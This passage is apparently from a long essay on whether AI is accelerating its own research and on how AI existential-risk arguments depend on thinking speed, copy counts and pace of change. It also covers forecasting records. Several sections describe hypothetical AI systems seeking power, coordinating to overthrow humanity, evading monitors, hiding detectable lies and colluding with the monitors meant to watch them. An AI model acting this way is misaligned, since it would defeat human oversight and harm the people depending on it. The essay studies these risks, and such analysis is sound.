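The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, that score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure was 1.4 when models from all developers were included. METR suggests that Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, or that other developers may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

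METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Its staff are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it, but think that factors other than AI probably contributed to the speedup in late 2025. One candidate is the development of reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability and attributed it to these models. A new type of model can speed up progress even if people did all the research behind it.

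Outsiders cannot check METR's reasons for the 80%. METR writes that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" to avoid helping other developers. Even those with access to the redacted evidence found much of it open to several interpretations. METR is independent, so its judgment is more credible than a company's own claim, but readers still have to take the attribution to AI largely on trust.

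The figures of twice the progress and 45 times the code can both be right, partly because their baselines differ. METR's includes most of 2025, when Anthropic's engineers were already using AI to write code. More importantly, code is only part of a researcher's work, and research is only one source of progress. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers reported signs that it might do so soon.

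### Cotra's extrapolation

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, reasons backwards from its result. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if AI has doubled the overall rate of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. The argument has three steps:

1. A model's capabilities depend on both algorithms and training compute. If the two used to contribute equally and compute is still growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three.
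2. Better algorithms come from both researchers' work and experiments. If these matter equally and σ is 1, the researchers' work must speed up by the square of that number, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months it takes even more work to keep up the new pace. Cotra's rough estimate for today is ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a similar gain of about 12 times, though people can badly misjudge how much AI helps them. Cotra compares the situation to a time warp in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day outside. People and AI together would then work ten times faster, without any single AI that thinks ten times faster than a person at everything.

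If better models speed up the researchers further, the process compounds. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The extrapolation depends on those further speedups, and that condition is hard to meet because ideas keep getting harder to find. The gain from AI has to keep growing just to hold progress at twice the old rate, and has to grow even faster for progress to accelerate.

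Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate whether AI's boost to AI research grows fast enough for progress to accelerate without more people or chips. They estimate that this would require each extra point of capability on the Epoch index to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They put the actual figure at about 9% since the first coding agents, based on reports of how much AI helps engineers. At that rate, ten points would multiply research productivity by about 2.4, but a self-sustaining feedback loop needs about 4. They stress that both estimates are rough and that the 9% seems to be rising. Their paper came out in September 2026, before METR's assessment, so it is better evidence that the loop was not self-sustaining then than that it won't become so later.

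Tasks that AI cannot do may also limit how much it speeds up research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes improvements that yield more AI research from the same compute from those that let AI take over tasks only humans could do. If research needs all its tasks, improvements in efficiency alone soon stop helping. By Amdahl's law, an AI that did 95% of the work instantly would make research at most 20 times faster. For research to keep accelerating, AI must therefore take over more of the work as well as do it faster.

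However, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the details. Cautious forecasts have also been too low so far. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, despite his argument about AutomatedCorp.

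METR's result makes very low values of σ harder to believe. With σ at 0.5 and equal weights, no amount of extra thinking could have made algorithms improve three times as fast. A value of 0.8 would still cap research effort at 16 times its original level, and one doubling of progress is too little evidence to tell that value from one above 1. The difference would matter over the many more doublings that Cotra's extrapolation needs. If the acceleration stopped now and Anthropic kept up its current pace, a decade of progress at the earlier rate would take a little over five years.

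## Which existential risk arguments depend on speed

One can test how far a risk argument depends on fast thinking by assuming that every AI thinks at human pace and checking which premises remain plausible. Only the AI's speed changes, so it may still be smarter than any person, work around the clock and run in millions of copies.

The test rules out fast thinking but still allows fast change. If an argument depends on how quickly events move, the test shows whether those events require fast minds or only many minds.

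### Losing control because events move too fast

No argument gives speed a larger role than AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* (2024). It has four premises:

1. Advances in AI may bring very rapid changes in AI itself, in other technologies and in society.
2. Faster change gives people less control, because they need time to notice problems, understand them and choose a response.
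3. Events could become so fast that people have almost no part in them.
4. If people no longer have a continuing say in the future, it will probably turn out badly by human standards.

AI Impacts compares the problem to stopping a car, which keeps moving at full speed until the driver reacts:

stopping distance = speed × reaction time + braking distance

A government may have every power it needs to stop a harmful development and still use those powers too late. Similarly, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react at 30 metres per second travels 45 metres before braking, so even perfect brakes would not prevent a collision with something 40 metres ahead.

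Delay does more harm when a problem grows exponentially. Suppose a regulator needs 26 weeks to notice a problem and act on it. A problem that doubles every 26 weeks will be twice as large by then, while one that doubles every two weeks will be 8,192 times as large.

AI Impacts lists four kinds of speed that could drive the argument. The table applies the test to each.

| What becomes faster | With a speed multiplier of 1 |
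| --- | --- |
| AI systems act faster than the people they replace | Fails for anything that takes thought, though simple automatic reactions can still be very fast |
| New AI systems arrive faster than earlier technologies of similar importance | Survives if many copies can share the research |
| AI produces other technologies, such as weapons, unusually fast | Survives if research and testing can go on in parallel |
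| New technology changes society faster than before | Survives, because it depends on how quickly people and companies adopt the technology |

The argument therefore doesn't require AI systems to think faster than humans, but it does require the world to change faster than it does today. If AI systems were very capable but the world changed no faster than it does now, people would have as much time to respond as they currently have, and the first premise would be false.

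AI Impacts also lists the objection that AI may not speed up progress much more than earlier technologies did. METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before is evidence against this within AI research, but a doubling is far from the pace at which people would have no part in events. Another objection is that the argument would support alarm about a wide range of technologies. This is fair, because railways and the telegraph also sped up events, and the premises include no threshold for how fast is too fast. AI Impacts adds that anyone who predicts something as rare as the destruction of humanity should face a high burden of proof.

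It is also unclear how much deliberate steering has contributed to civilization's survival. If it has contributed very little, losing it would matter less than the fourth premise implies. However, the outcomes of several nuclear crises seem to have depended on a few people who took the time to think.

Handing decisions to fast machines is dangerous only if the machines do the wrong thing and nobody can correct them in time. The fourth premise is also weak because the machines' speed is not a reason to expect this. An airbag, for example, inflates long before the driver could decide anything, and it makes drivers safer.

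### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse defend more fully the claim that events could move too fast for human decisions to keep up. Worldwide research effort grows by less than 5% a year, but they estimate that the total thinking done by AI is growing more than 500 times faster than the total done by people. Once the AI total rivals the human one, overall research effort should grow at roughly the AI rate. They expect this to bring a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years. Their argument depends on the total amount of thinking, so it passes the test if enough of the research can be done in parallel.

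To illustrate this, they compress the events of 1925 to 2025 into the ten years after 1925. The first person walks on the Moon in mid-1929. The Second World War takes about seven months, and the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have led to a quite different and much riskier course.

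MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about "asymmetric acceleration", in which technology speeds up while people and their institutions do not. If everything sped up equally, the same events would happen sooner. They compare asymmetric acceleration to a century of normal technological progress in which everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. Institutions also have fixed schedules. A key US meeting on authorizing Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the regulator had to give at least 15 days' public notice.

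The missile crisis example speeds up physical events along with everything else, which makes it more alarming than a real acceleration might be. AI would not have made Soviet ships cross the Atlantic ten times faster, so the leaders would still have had days. The physical steps that slow down a fast AI also give people time to respond to it, but they offer little protection in a crisis that takes place entirely in software.

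MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that speed makes other dangers worse, not that it is a danger in itself. The dangers they list include new weapons and a seizure of power, either by an AI or by whoever controls one. With faster progress, people would have to deal with these in quick succession, with no time to learn from mistakes. They expect AI advisers to improve decisions, but only up to a point, because people would still have to understand the advice and institutions would still have to act on it. They do not claim that faster progress is worse overall, since it could also bring better medicine and great wealth.

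### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, trading programs briefly acted too fast for the people supposed to control them. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official account by two US regulators. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which track the S&P 500 share index and were worth about $4.1 billion in total. The program sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

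That rule created a feedback loop. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell very rapidly, traded contracts among themselves, which raised the trading volume. The selling program therefore sold faster, even though too few buyers wanted to keep the contracts. Misunderstood Finance's *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010) reprints the official lessons, one of which is that high volume is not a reliable sign that a market can absorb more sales.

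The program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. The price fell 1.7% in one 15-second period, according to *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* in the trade publication FOW. By 2:45:28, standing offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of that morning's level.

At that moment the exchange's software stopped all trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The exchange had programmed it to do so whenever a chain of automatic orders would push the price more than six index points in either direction. During the pause, traders and their programs could still enter, change or cancel orders. The exchange then reopened the market with an auction, as it does each morning. Prices steadied, and by 3:08 the E-mini was nearly back to where it had been before the fall, even though the original program had kept selling until 2:51.

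Five seconds is too short for a person to work out what has gone wrong. The exchange, in a response also quoted by Misunderstood Finance, said the pause let market participants supply the missing buy orders, and many of those participants were presumably programs. People controlled the outcome only by choosing the rule beforehand. Still, this is evidence that people can restrain much faster machines if they set up the restraint in advance.

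But the pause covered only one contract. Buyers for many individual shares were disappearing at about the same time, and between 2:40 and 3:00 more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. In June the regulators approved a wider and slower safeguard, which halts trading in a share on every US market for five minutes if its price moves 10% within five minutes (CNNMoney, 2010).

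Speed was only part of the cause. While the program was selling, investors who wanted to reduce their holdings sold about 80,000 E-mini contracts and investors who wanted to add to theirs bought about 50,000, leaving 30,000 for other traders to buy. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders and other short-term intermediaries never held more than 6,000 between them. The high-frequency traders followed the same trading pattern as on the previous three days and did not cause the crash, according to slides presenting an earlier version of the study. A sale that large might have moved prices even if all trading had happened at human speed, but someone carrying it out by hand would probably have noticed the price falling and slowed down.

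The crash leaves out the hardest part of an AI catastrophe, which is that a power-seeking AI might expect a safeguard like the pause and plan for it. The trading programs did not try to get round the pause. The exchange could also stop every trade in the contract with one switch, but the world economy has no such switch. The damage was small enough that most prices recovered within half an hour.

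### Speed and harmful goals

The market crash was unintended. Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, argues in *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity* that a system that aims for the wrong state of the world is much more dangerous than one that does accidental damage. A system with such an aim can look for ways around the people trying to stop it.

An argument that speed leads to catastrophe also needs a harmful goal or a person who misuses the system, because speed only makes a system do the same things faster. An AI that checked tax returns at 10,000 times human speed would just finish them sooner. The closest thing to an exception is a fast mistake in a system that controls something destructive, such as automated weapons. Even then, people must have given the system that control and left out any safeguard that could stop it.

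The argument from Yudkowsky, Soares and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute depends on AI having harmful goals. It has four steps: AI progress will not stop at the human level, superintelligent AI will very likely pursue goals, those goals will very likely be the wrong ones, and a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethally dangerous. The institute supports the third step by arguing that most goals a superintelligence could have would be very bad for people. That does not establish how likely a bad goal is, because developers do not pick goals at random. The third step also depends on the institute's view that today's methods cannot reliably give an AI the right goals.

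The argument uses speed only in its first step, as one of several reasons to expect machines to surpass people. The institute also points out that the human birth canal has limited the size of our brains, while developers can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. Engineers can also redesign an AI that is already in use. These other reasons would still hold if AI thought only as fast as humans.

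But the argument would lose its most measurable premise. The estimate that machines could think 10,000 times faster than people is at least based on known switching rates, whereas nobody can say how much better than humans machines could reason. If machines thought only as fast as people, their whole advantage would have to come from better reasoning or greater numbers.

The case also depends on how fast AI progresses. A commenter on the institute's forum post of the same essay objected that its conclusions effectively rely on a very fast transition from near-human to vastly superhuman AI. With about three years to work on near-human systems, the commenter suggested, people might learn how to make later systems safe. This objection would still apply with the multiplier set to 1, because it concerns the pace of progress.

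### A population of human-level copies

*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), also by Karnofsky, asks what would happen if AI systems were no more capable than people. He assumes an AI that can do anything a person could do working remotely from a computer. Developing such a system would take far more computing than running one copy, so its developer could use the same computers to run a great many copies:

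copies running for a year = operations used in training ÷ (operations per second for one copy × seconds in a year)

Karnofsky assumes that training takes 10^30 operations and that running each copy takes 10^14 operations per second. The computing power used for training could then run roughly 320 million copies for a year (about 32 million seconds). That is more than 1,000 times the workforce of Intel or Google, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money and rent more hardware.

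This argument does not depend on speed, because each copy is supposed to do roughly the work of one person. If running a copy 100 times faster took 100 times as much computing power, computers that could run 320 million copies at human speed could run only 3.2 million fast ones, and the total amount of work would be the same. Speed would still strengthen the argument, since the fast copies could revise a plan before people had reacted to the first version.

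The number of copies matters much more and depends heavily on the assumptions. If training took only 10^27 operations and each copy still needed 10^14 per second, the developer could run about 320,000 copies, about as many as a very large company has employees. Their number would have to grow a great deal before they could rival humanity.

Karnofsky also assumes, for the sake of argument, that the AIs coordinate to overthrow humanity. He expects people to object that AIs belonging to different companies and governments would hold each other in check. He replies that this would not help if the AIs had different goals from people and were willing to work together. Such cooperation is easy to imagine among copies of a single model, which would probably share their goals, but harder to imagine among rival models from different developers.

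He does not expect warning signs to be enough either. Revolutions have warning signs, but people start fighting quite suddenly once they see a chance to win together. The surprise in that comparison comes from coordination, and the revolutionaries think no faster than the government.

### Power-seeking systems

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets out a case that does not mention thinking speed in any of its premises. There are six, and each assumes that the earlier ones are true:

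1. By 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as research or military strategy, and that make plans with an understanding of how power would help them.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and use these systems.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would, but that still look attractive to use.
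4. Some systems in use will seek power in harmful ways, causing more than $1 trillion of damage in total.
5. This will continue until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith says that serious risk does not require AI abilities to improve quickly or abruptly. He does not assume an intelligence explosion or a single group far ahead of the rest.

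The pace of progress does affect the fifth premise. Carlsmith expects "warning shots", in which people catch weaker systems lying or trying to escape from test environments. The less calendar time between the first serious warning and the arrival of much more capable systems, the less people can learn from that warning. Fast thinking could make this worse by shortening the time between an attempt to seize power and its success.

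Slower progress would help, but Carlsmith doubts that it would be enough. Developers might train an AI to stop telling the lies they can detect, and mistake this for honesty. More capable systems would also be better at predicting what people will notice, so warning signs could become rarer as the danger grew. And some developers might go ahead despite the warnings. Similarly, climate change is still getting worse, even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and had begun to form a consensus by the 1980s.

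Some precedents are more encouraging. After several nuclear accidents, countries such as the United States built far less nuclear power than they might have, and people have largely avoided human cloning for ethical reasons. Carlsmith thinks failures by AI systems could lead to similar restrictions. In 2021 he put the probability of catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later he raised it to more than 10%. His estimate is the product of six probabilities, so if the fifth probability were half as large in a slower world, the total would also be halved, which would still leave a substantial risk.

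### Slow loss of control

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes two ways people could lose control of a world that had come to depend on AI. He rejects the usual picture of an AI that takes its creators by surprise.

In the first, AI makes people much better at pursuing goals they can measure. Reducing reported crimes is easier than preventing crime, and persuading voters is easier than helping them decide well. Companies and governments use AI to improve the figures, and the figures gradually stop reflecting what people care about. For a while people notice and correct the problem. Eventually the systems become too complex for people to correct, and there may be no point at which everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

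The second concerns AI systems that seek influence. Developers train AI by keeping whatever performs well, and a system that seeks influence has reason to perform well because doing so gains it more influence. Such systems behave usefully until people could no longer recover from a widespread failure. Then a shock, such as a war or a cyberattack, sets off a series of breakdowns, and the systems have more to gain from the chaos than from good behaviour.

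Neither route requires AI to think faster than humans. The final series of breakdowns could be rapid, somewhat like the Flash Crash, but by then people would already have lost the ability to recover. Christiano thinks fast progress makes both problems worse, but he writes, "I'm scared even if we have several years". In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he said some risk would remain if almost any one of the factors he listed were removed. He also told the podcast AXRP (2021) that once people had delegated their work to 100 billion AI workers, they could not reverse the decision, because nearly everyone doing anything in the world would oppose doing so. Like Karnofsky's argument about copies, this one depends on the number of AIs rather than their speed.

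The argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) does not even require any AI to seek power. It starts from the claim that economies, governments and cultures currently serve people reasonably well. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also because the systems depend on them. About 60% of US national income goes to labour, and a state that relies on taxes from its citizens' work has a reason to keep them healthy and fairly content.

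If AI replaces people in most of these roles, both kinds of influence weaken. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to follow any harmful incentives in these systems more effectively than people do. Problems in one system would then spread to the others. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers could use the money to influence the law. People might eventually be unable to influence their future or even secure what they need to live.

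Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends mainly on AI being a cheaper or better substitute for people. An AI that worked at half human speed for a hundredth of the wage would still replace many workers. They also say that AI labour may be too fast, large and complex for people to oversee, and that regulation may fall behind. Both would make the problem worse, but the argument works without them.

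A slow process gives people time to object. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios for including only feedback that makes matters worse. He says they show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, although history suggests that people would organize and fight over the changes. He also expects that major social conflict could begin before advanced AI arrives, because people believe it is coming.

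Kulveit and colleagues answer the objection that people will resist by arguing that companies and countries that hold back will lose out to those that don't, and that AI may make it harder for people to organize. They may be right, but their conclusion then depends on whether humans lose their influence before opposition grows strong enough to prevent it. The number of years this process takes could decide the outcome, but the speed at which an AI thinks hardly affects it.

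### Faster defenders

The most important of AI Impacts' objections to the argument about speed is that AI could also speed up the people and systems that detect and respond to threats. Carlsmith similarly argues that a power-seeking AI that was good at hacking would face the security of its own time, which other AI systems would have helped to build, rather than today's.

An equal speedup leaves the balance between an attack and the defence against it unchanged if both consist entirely of thinking, but usually at least one also involves other steps. Suppose an attacker needs ten days of thought to find and exploit a weakness, and a defender needs five days to analyse it and five more to get approval and install the fix. At human speed they finish together. If both think 100 times faster, the attacker needs 2.4 hours and the defender still needs just over five days.

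Speed can also favor defenders. If a plot requires months of construction or buying unusual equipment, the attacker gains little from faster thinking, but a fast monitor could find signs of the plot in millions of records within minutes. Carlsmith notes that developing and manufacturing new technology can take a lot of infrastructure, which is hard to hide. Defenders could gain more by shortening their own delays in advance, for example by agreeing who may shut down a system without waiting for a meeting.

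Defenders who rely on AI must also be able to trust it. Christiano calls attempts to suppress influence-seeking systems "immune systems", and says they work only while they can outthink the systems they watch. If those systems are cleverer than people, the immune system has to be automated too, and its training could also make it influence-seeking. A faster monitor would not solve this problem, because a monitor that helped the systems it was watching would hide their actions just as quickly.

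People could check only a small part of the monitors' work themselves. An AI at 100 times human speed does the equivalent of 2,400 hours of human thinking a day. A person who can review work in a tenth of the time it would take to do it gets through 80 hours' worth in an eight-hour day, or about 3%. A hundred copies at human speed would create the same backlog, but they would give people more time between a bad decision and its consequences.

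When people don't have time to intervene, they have to rely on limits that take effect automatically. The exchange in 2010 could rely on its five-second pause because the rule behind it was simple enough to state in one sentence and engineers could test it beforehand. A monitor that has to judge whether a much smarter system is deceiving people cannot be that simple.

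## Whether anyone is an expert on such systems

Nobody has ever dealt with a mind that thinks as well as a person and thousands of times faster. Some people conclude that nobody is an expert on such minds, and that predictions about them deserve little weight. The argument has two premises:

1. People become experts on something by dealing with it many times and finding out when they were wrong.
2. Nobody has dealt with a general AI that thinks far faster than a person.

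The premise about AI is true, since no current system is both that general and that fast. The premise about expertise is true of only some kinds of knowledge.

### When experience makes an expert

The psychologist Gary Klein admired the quick judgments of firefighters and nurses, while his fellow psychologist Daniel Kahneman had documented the overconfidence of professionals such as stock pickers. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that a person's intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for the available cues to predict what happens, and the person must have had long practice with quick, clear feedback. Chess players meet both conditions, but people who predict world politics decades ahead meet neither. Kahneman and Klein also warned that people's confidence in a judgment is a poor guide to its accuracy.

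James Shanteau's *Competence in Experts* (1992) compares professions. Weather forecasters, astronomers and livestock judges tend to perform well, while stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and parole officers tend to perform badly. Shanteau attributes much of the difference to their tasks. Experts do better when similar problems keep coming up, when they learn the results, and when they can break a problem into parts. They do worse when each case is unique or when they have to predict behaviour.

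A general AI at 10,000 times human speed is a bad subject by almost all of these standards. There are no past cases to learn from, and people need to predict its behaviour. Forecasters' only advantage is that they may be able to break the problem into parts.

People can predict things they have never experienced if they have a well-tested theory. Nobody had landed on the Moon before 1969, but engineers could calculate most of what the spacecraft needed to do, and they had tested its parts separately. Some questions about fast AI are similar. For example, physicists can calculate how far a signal travels in two microseconds without having observed a fast AI. But no tested theory predicts what goals a superhuman AI would have, or how it would behave once it could outthink the people watching it, so the claim that nobody is an expert seems right on those questions.

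### A subject without a field

The lack of experts was already a problem for people trying to predict when advanced AI would arrive. Karnofsky wrote in *AI Timelines* in 2021 that such questions "have no 'field' of experts devoted to studying them". They draw on many existing fields, and no job or degree covers them all. Comparing an AI model with a brain takes some neuroscience, and judging whether AI could cause explosive economic growth takes economics. Estimating the chance of a breakthrough from how many years people have already tried is a problem in probability.

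Karnofsky thought AI researchers had some of the knowledge needed to forecast such systems, but he saw signs that they were not thinking very hard about the question. He also regarded forecasting as a separate skill from building AI systems. He wrote that relying on AI researchers alone would be like relying on solar energy or oil companies to forecast climate change.

Open Philanthropy, the foundation Karnofsky then helped to run, tried to fill the gap with long reports on the separate questions. Neuroscientists, economists and machine learning researchers reviewed several of them. Some reviewers disagreed on significant points, but Karnofsky found no case where a report contradicted a clear consensus. This is only mild support for the reports, since many of the questions had no consensus to contradict. He also doubted that the subject would ever become a normal academic field, because forecasting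 AI seemed to him more like predicting who will win an election than like political science, the study of how governments work. He still argued for acting before a consensus exists.

Something closer to a field has developed since then. METR and other evaluators measure what new models can do, and the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, collects predictions and later checks them. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the institute's largest current project, LEAP, a monthly survey of computer scientists, economists, technologists and the public. Someone who predicts a benchmark score can now find out within months whether the prediction was right. This is the kind of feedback Kahneman and Klein had in mind, although it covers only the near future.

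Some of the forecasters are now AI systems. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that the best of them equal or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. Nobody yet knows how much of this skill carries over to less ordinary ones. In September 2026 the institute launched a dashboard, described in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), on which several AI models estimate the probability of catastrophes. The models may reason well, but, like people, they have no experience of an AI catastrophe.

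### The record of past forecasts

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012) examines 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third placed it about 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts and those that had already failed. Armstrong and Sotala also found that the task has most of the features on Shanteau's list that are associated with poor performance.

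Early predictions about AI tended to be too optimistic. More recent ones have often been too pessimistic, as a series of surveys led by Katja Grace of AI Impacts shows. The first, in 2016, asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach various milestones, such as writing a good high school essay. The blogger Scott Alexander later checked the answers in *Through a Glass Darkly* and found no consistent bias. The researchers had placed six milestones too early and six too late, and had correctly predicted 2023 for the essay.

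Grace repeated the questions in 2022, and the forecasts were much worse. Nine milestones arrived earlier than the new panel expected and none arrived later. Eight of the nine fell outside the panel's 90% confidence range. Some had already happened before the survey, such as a program beating top professionals at poker in 2019, which the panel expected in 2027. ChatGPT reached five more about three months after the survey, though the panel had expected those to take between four and ten years.

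Alexander suspects that the 2016 panel was partly lucky. People who don't know when something will happen may choose a delay that sounds reasonable, and choose much the same delay whenever someone asks. If the respondents had done only this, their predicted dates would have moved six years later between the two surveys. The dates would have stayed the same if respondents had been predicting actual dates and had learned nothing new. The typical date moved three years, halfway between these outcomes.

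The next survey was much larger. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report the answers of 2,778 researchers, collected in late 2023. The wording of the questions made a large difference:

| What the survey asked | Combined answer |
| --- | --- |
| When will machines do every task better and more cheaply than people? | 50% chance by 2047 |
| When could machines do every occupation better and more cheaply than people? | 50% chance by 2116 |
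| In how many years will there be a 50% chance of machines doing every task better? | 17 years |
| How likely is this within 10, 20 and 50 years? | Equivalent to a 50% chance in 34 years |

An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that was better than humans at every task should also be better at every occupation. Yet the respondents' forecasts for tasks and occupations are 69 years apart. Grace and colleagues suggest that some respondents may have considered physical work only when they read about occupations, or may have imagined companies adopting the machines. They also asked about several particular jobs before asking about all occupations, which may have changed the answers. They do not know which wording gives more accurate forecasts, and they describe the respondents as "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting".

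The survey also asked about the risk of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. For one version of the question, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, which is much higher because some researchers gave very high probabilities. The paper also reports a median of about 50% for a similar question asked at a public event at Harvard, though people who attend an event on AI risk are probably more worried than most. Neither the researchers nor the attendees had any way to check their answers.

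Mathematics was the largest recent surprise. In the 2023 survey, researchers expected AI to be able to wire a new house five years before it could prove theorems good enough for top journals. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that another survey, of more than 1,000 researchers in December 2024, gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem. In September 2026, AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of a few that each carry a million-dollar prize, about 28 years before the survey's median date.

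Todd expected faster progress than most people did, but still underestimated it. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, by the end of 2026. It had reached 94% by September. He finds that the leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic, while experts, superforecasters and the public were too pessimistic. Most forecasters, including Todd, were more accurate about the economy, correctly expecting no large effects on employment or output by now.

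Some detailed forecasts did predict faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes AI automating its own research and becoming superintelligent during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised this estimate to about 75%. A scenario that many people considered extreme has therefore been closer to events than the surveys were, at least on what can be measured so far. Its predictions about superintelligence remain untested.

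### Experts and superforecasters

If AI researchers lack forecasting skills, skilled forecasters might do better. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly on political and economic questions whose answers become known fairly soon. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought 80 of them together with 89 experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Over four months the participants made forecasts, explained them in writing and tried to persuade one another. The institute rewarded accurate forecasts and good explanations.

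The longest forecasts could not be checked until 2100, so they were judged by reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will answer. This gives them a reason to take the question seriously, but it tests how well they predict other people's opinions, so if everybody shares the same mistake, they all score well.

The groups disagreed most about AI. The median expert put the probability of human extinction caused by AI by 2100 at 3%, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%, according to the Longterm Wiki, an online reference site. The debate hardly brought the two sides closer.

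Hadshar, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, reports that the superforecasters' estimates of the date of advanced AI became about 38% less spread out during the tournament, while the AI specialists' estimates became about 35% more spread out. Only nine specialists answered that question, so one or two people could account for much of the increase. The superforecasters' median date was 2060, and the specialists' was 2046.

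Many of the answers were also inconsistent. In a survey after the tournament, the AI specialists gave a 15% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, but only a 5% chance that it would do so before 2100. Anything that happens before 2070 also happens before 2100, so the second probability can't be lower. The superforecasters made the same mistake on a smaller scale, with 3.8% and 3%. The 2070 question used the term "transformative AI", which it defined as growth of this size, and people may have responded more to the name than to the definition.

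The institute has since checked the 38 of the 172 questions that already have answers. Its report, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows that both groups had underestimated AI. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts had given this result a probability of 8.6%, and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across four AI questions, the experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% for the superforecasters.

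This does not mean that the experts are right about extinction. Over all 38 questions, which also covered weapons and climate technology, the two groups were about equally accurate. For example, both expected clean hydrogen to become much cheaper than it did. The typical participant also did no better than a simple extrapolation of existing trends. Combining the participants' forecasts improved accuracy considerably, which is a reason to prefer a group's median to any one member's view.

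The most important result for existential risk is that forecasters' short-term accuracy was almost unrelated to their estimates of long-term danger. The tournament therefore provides little evidence about which side to trust. If the most accurate forecasters had been consistently more worried, or less, that would have been a reason to lean towards their view.

### Whether the probabilities are worth anything

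The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Their essay *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024) considers three ways to justify a probability. An insurer can count how often similar events have happened, but there are no past cases of AI causing human extinction. An astronomer can use well-tested physics to calculate the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth, but no such theory exists for AI. The third way is to rely on a forecaster's personal judgment, which people trust when the forecaster has a record of success, but nobody can build such a record for an event that happens at most once.

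The tournament's own figures show how difficult it would be to check them. Suppose one forecaster gives a 3% chance of extinction by 2100 and another gives 0.38%. If humanity survives, the first forecaster had given that outcome a probability of 97% and the second 99.62%:

99.62 ÷ 97 ≈ 1.03

If one forecaster puts the risk at 3% and another at 0.38%, survival is only about 3% more likely under the lower estimate. Telling the two forecasters apart with any confidence would require observing about 100 similar civilizations. The chance that all of them survived would be about 5% if the true risk were 3%, and about 68% if it were 0.38%.

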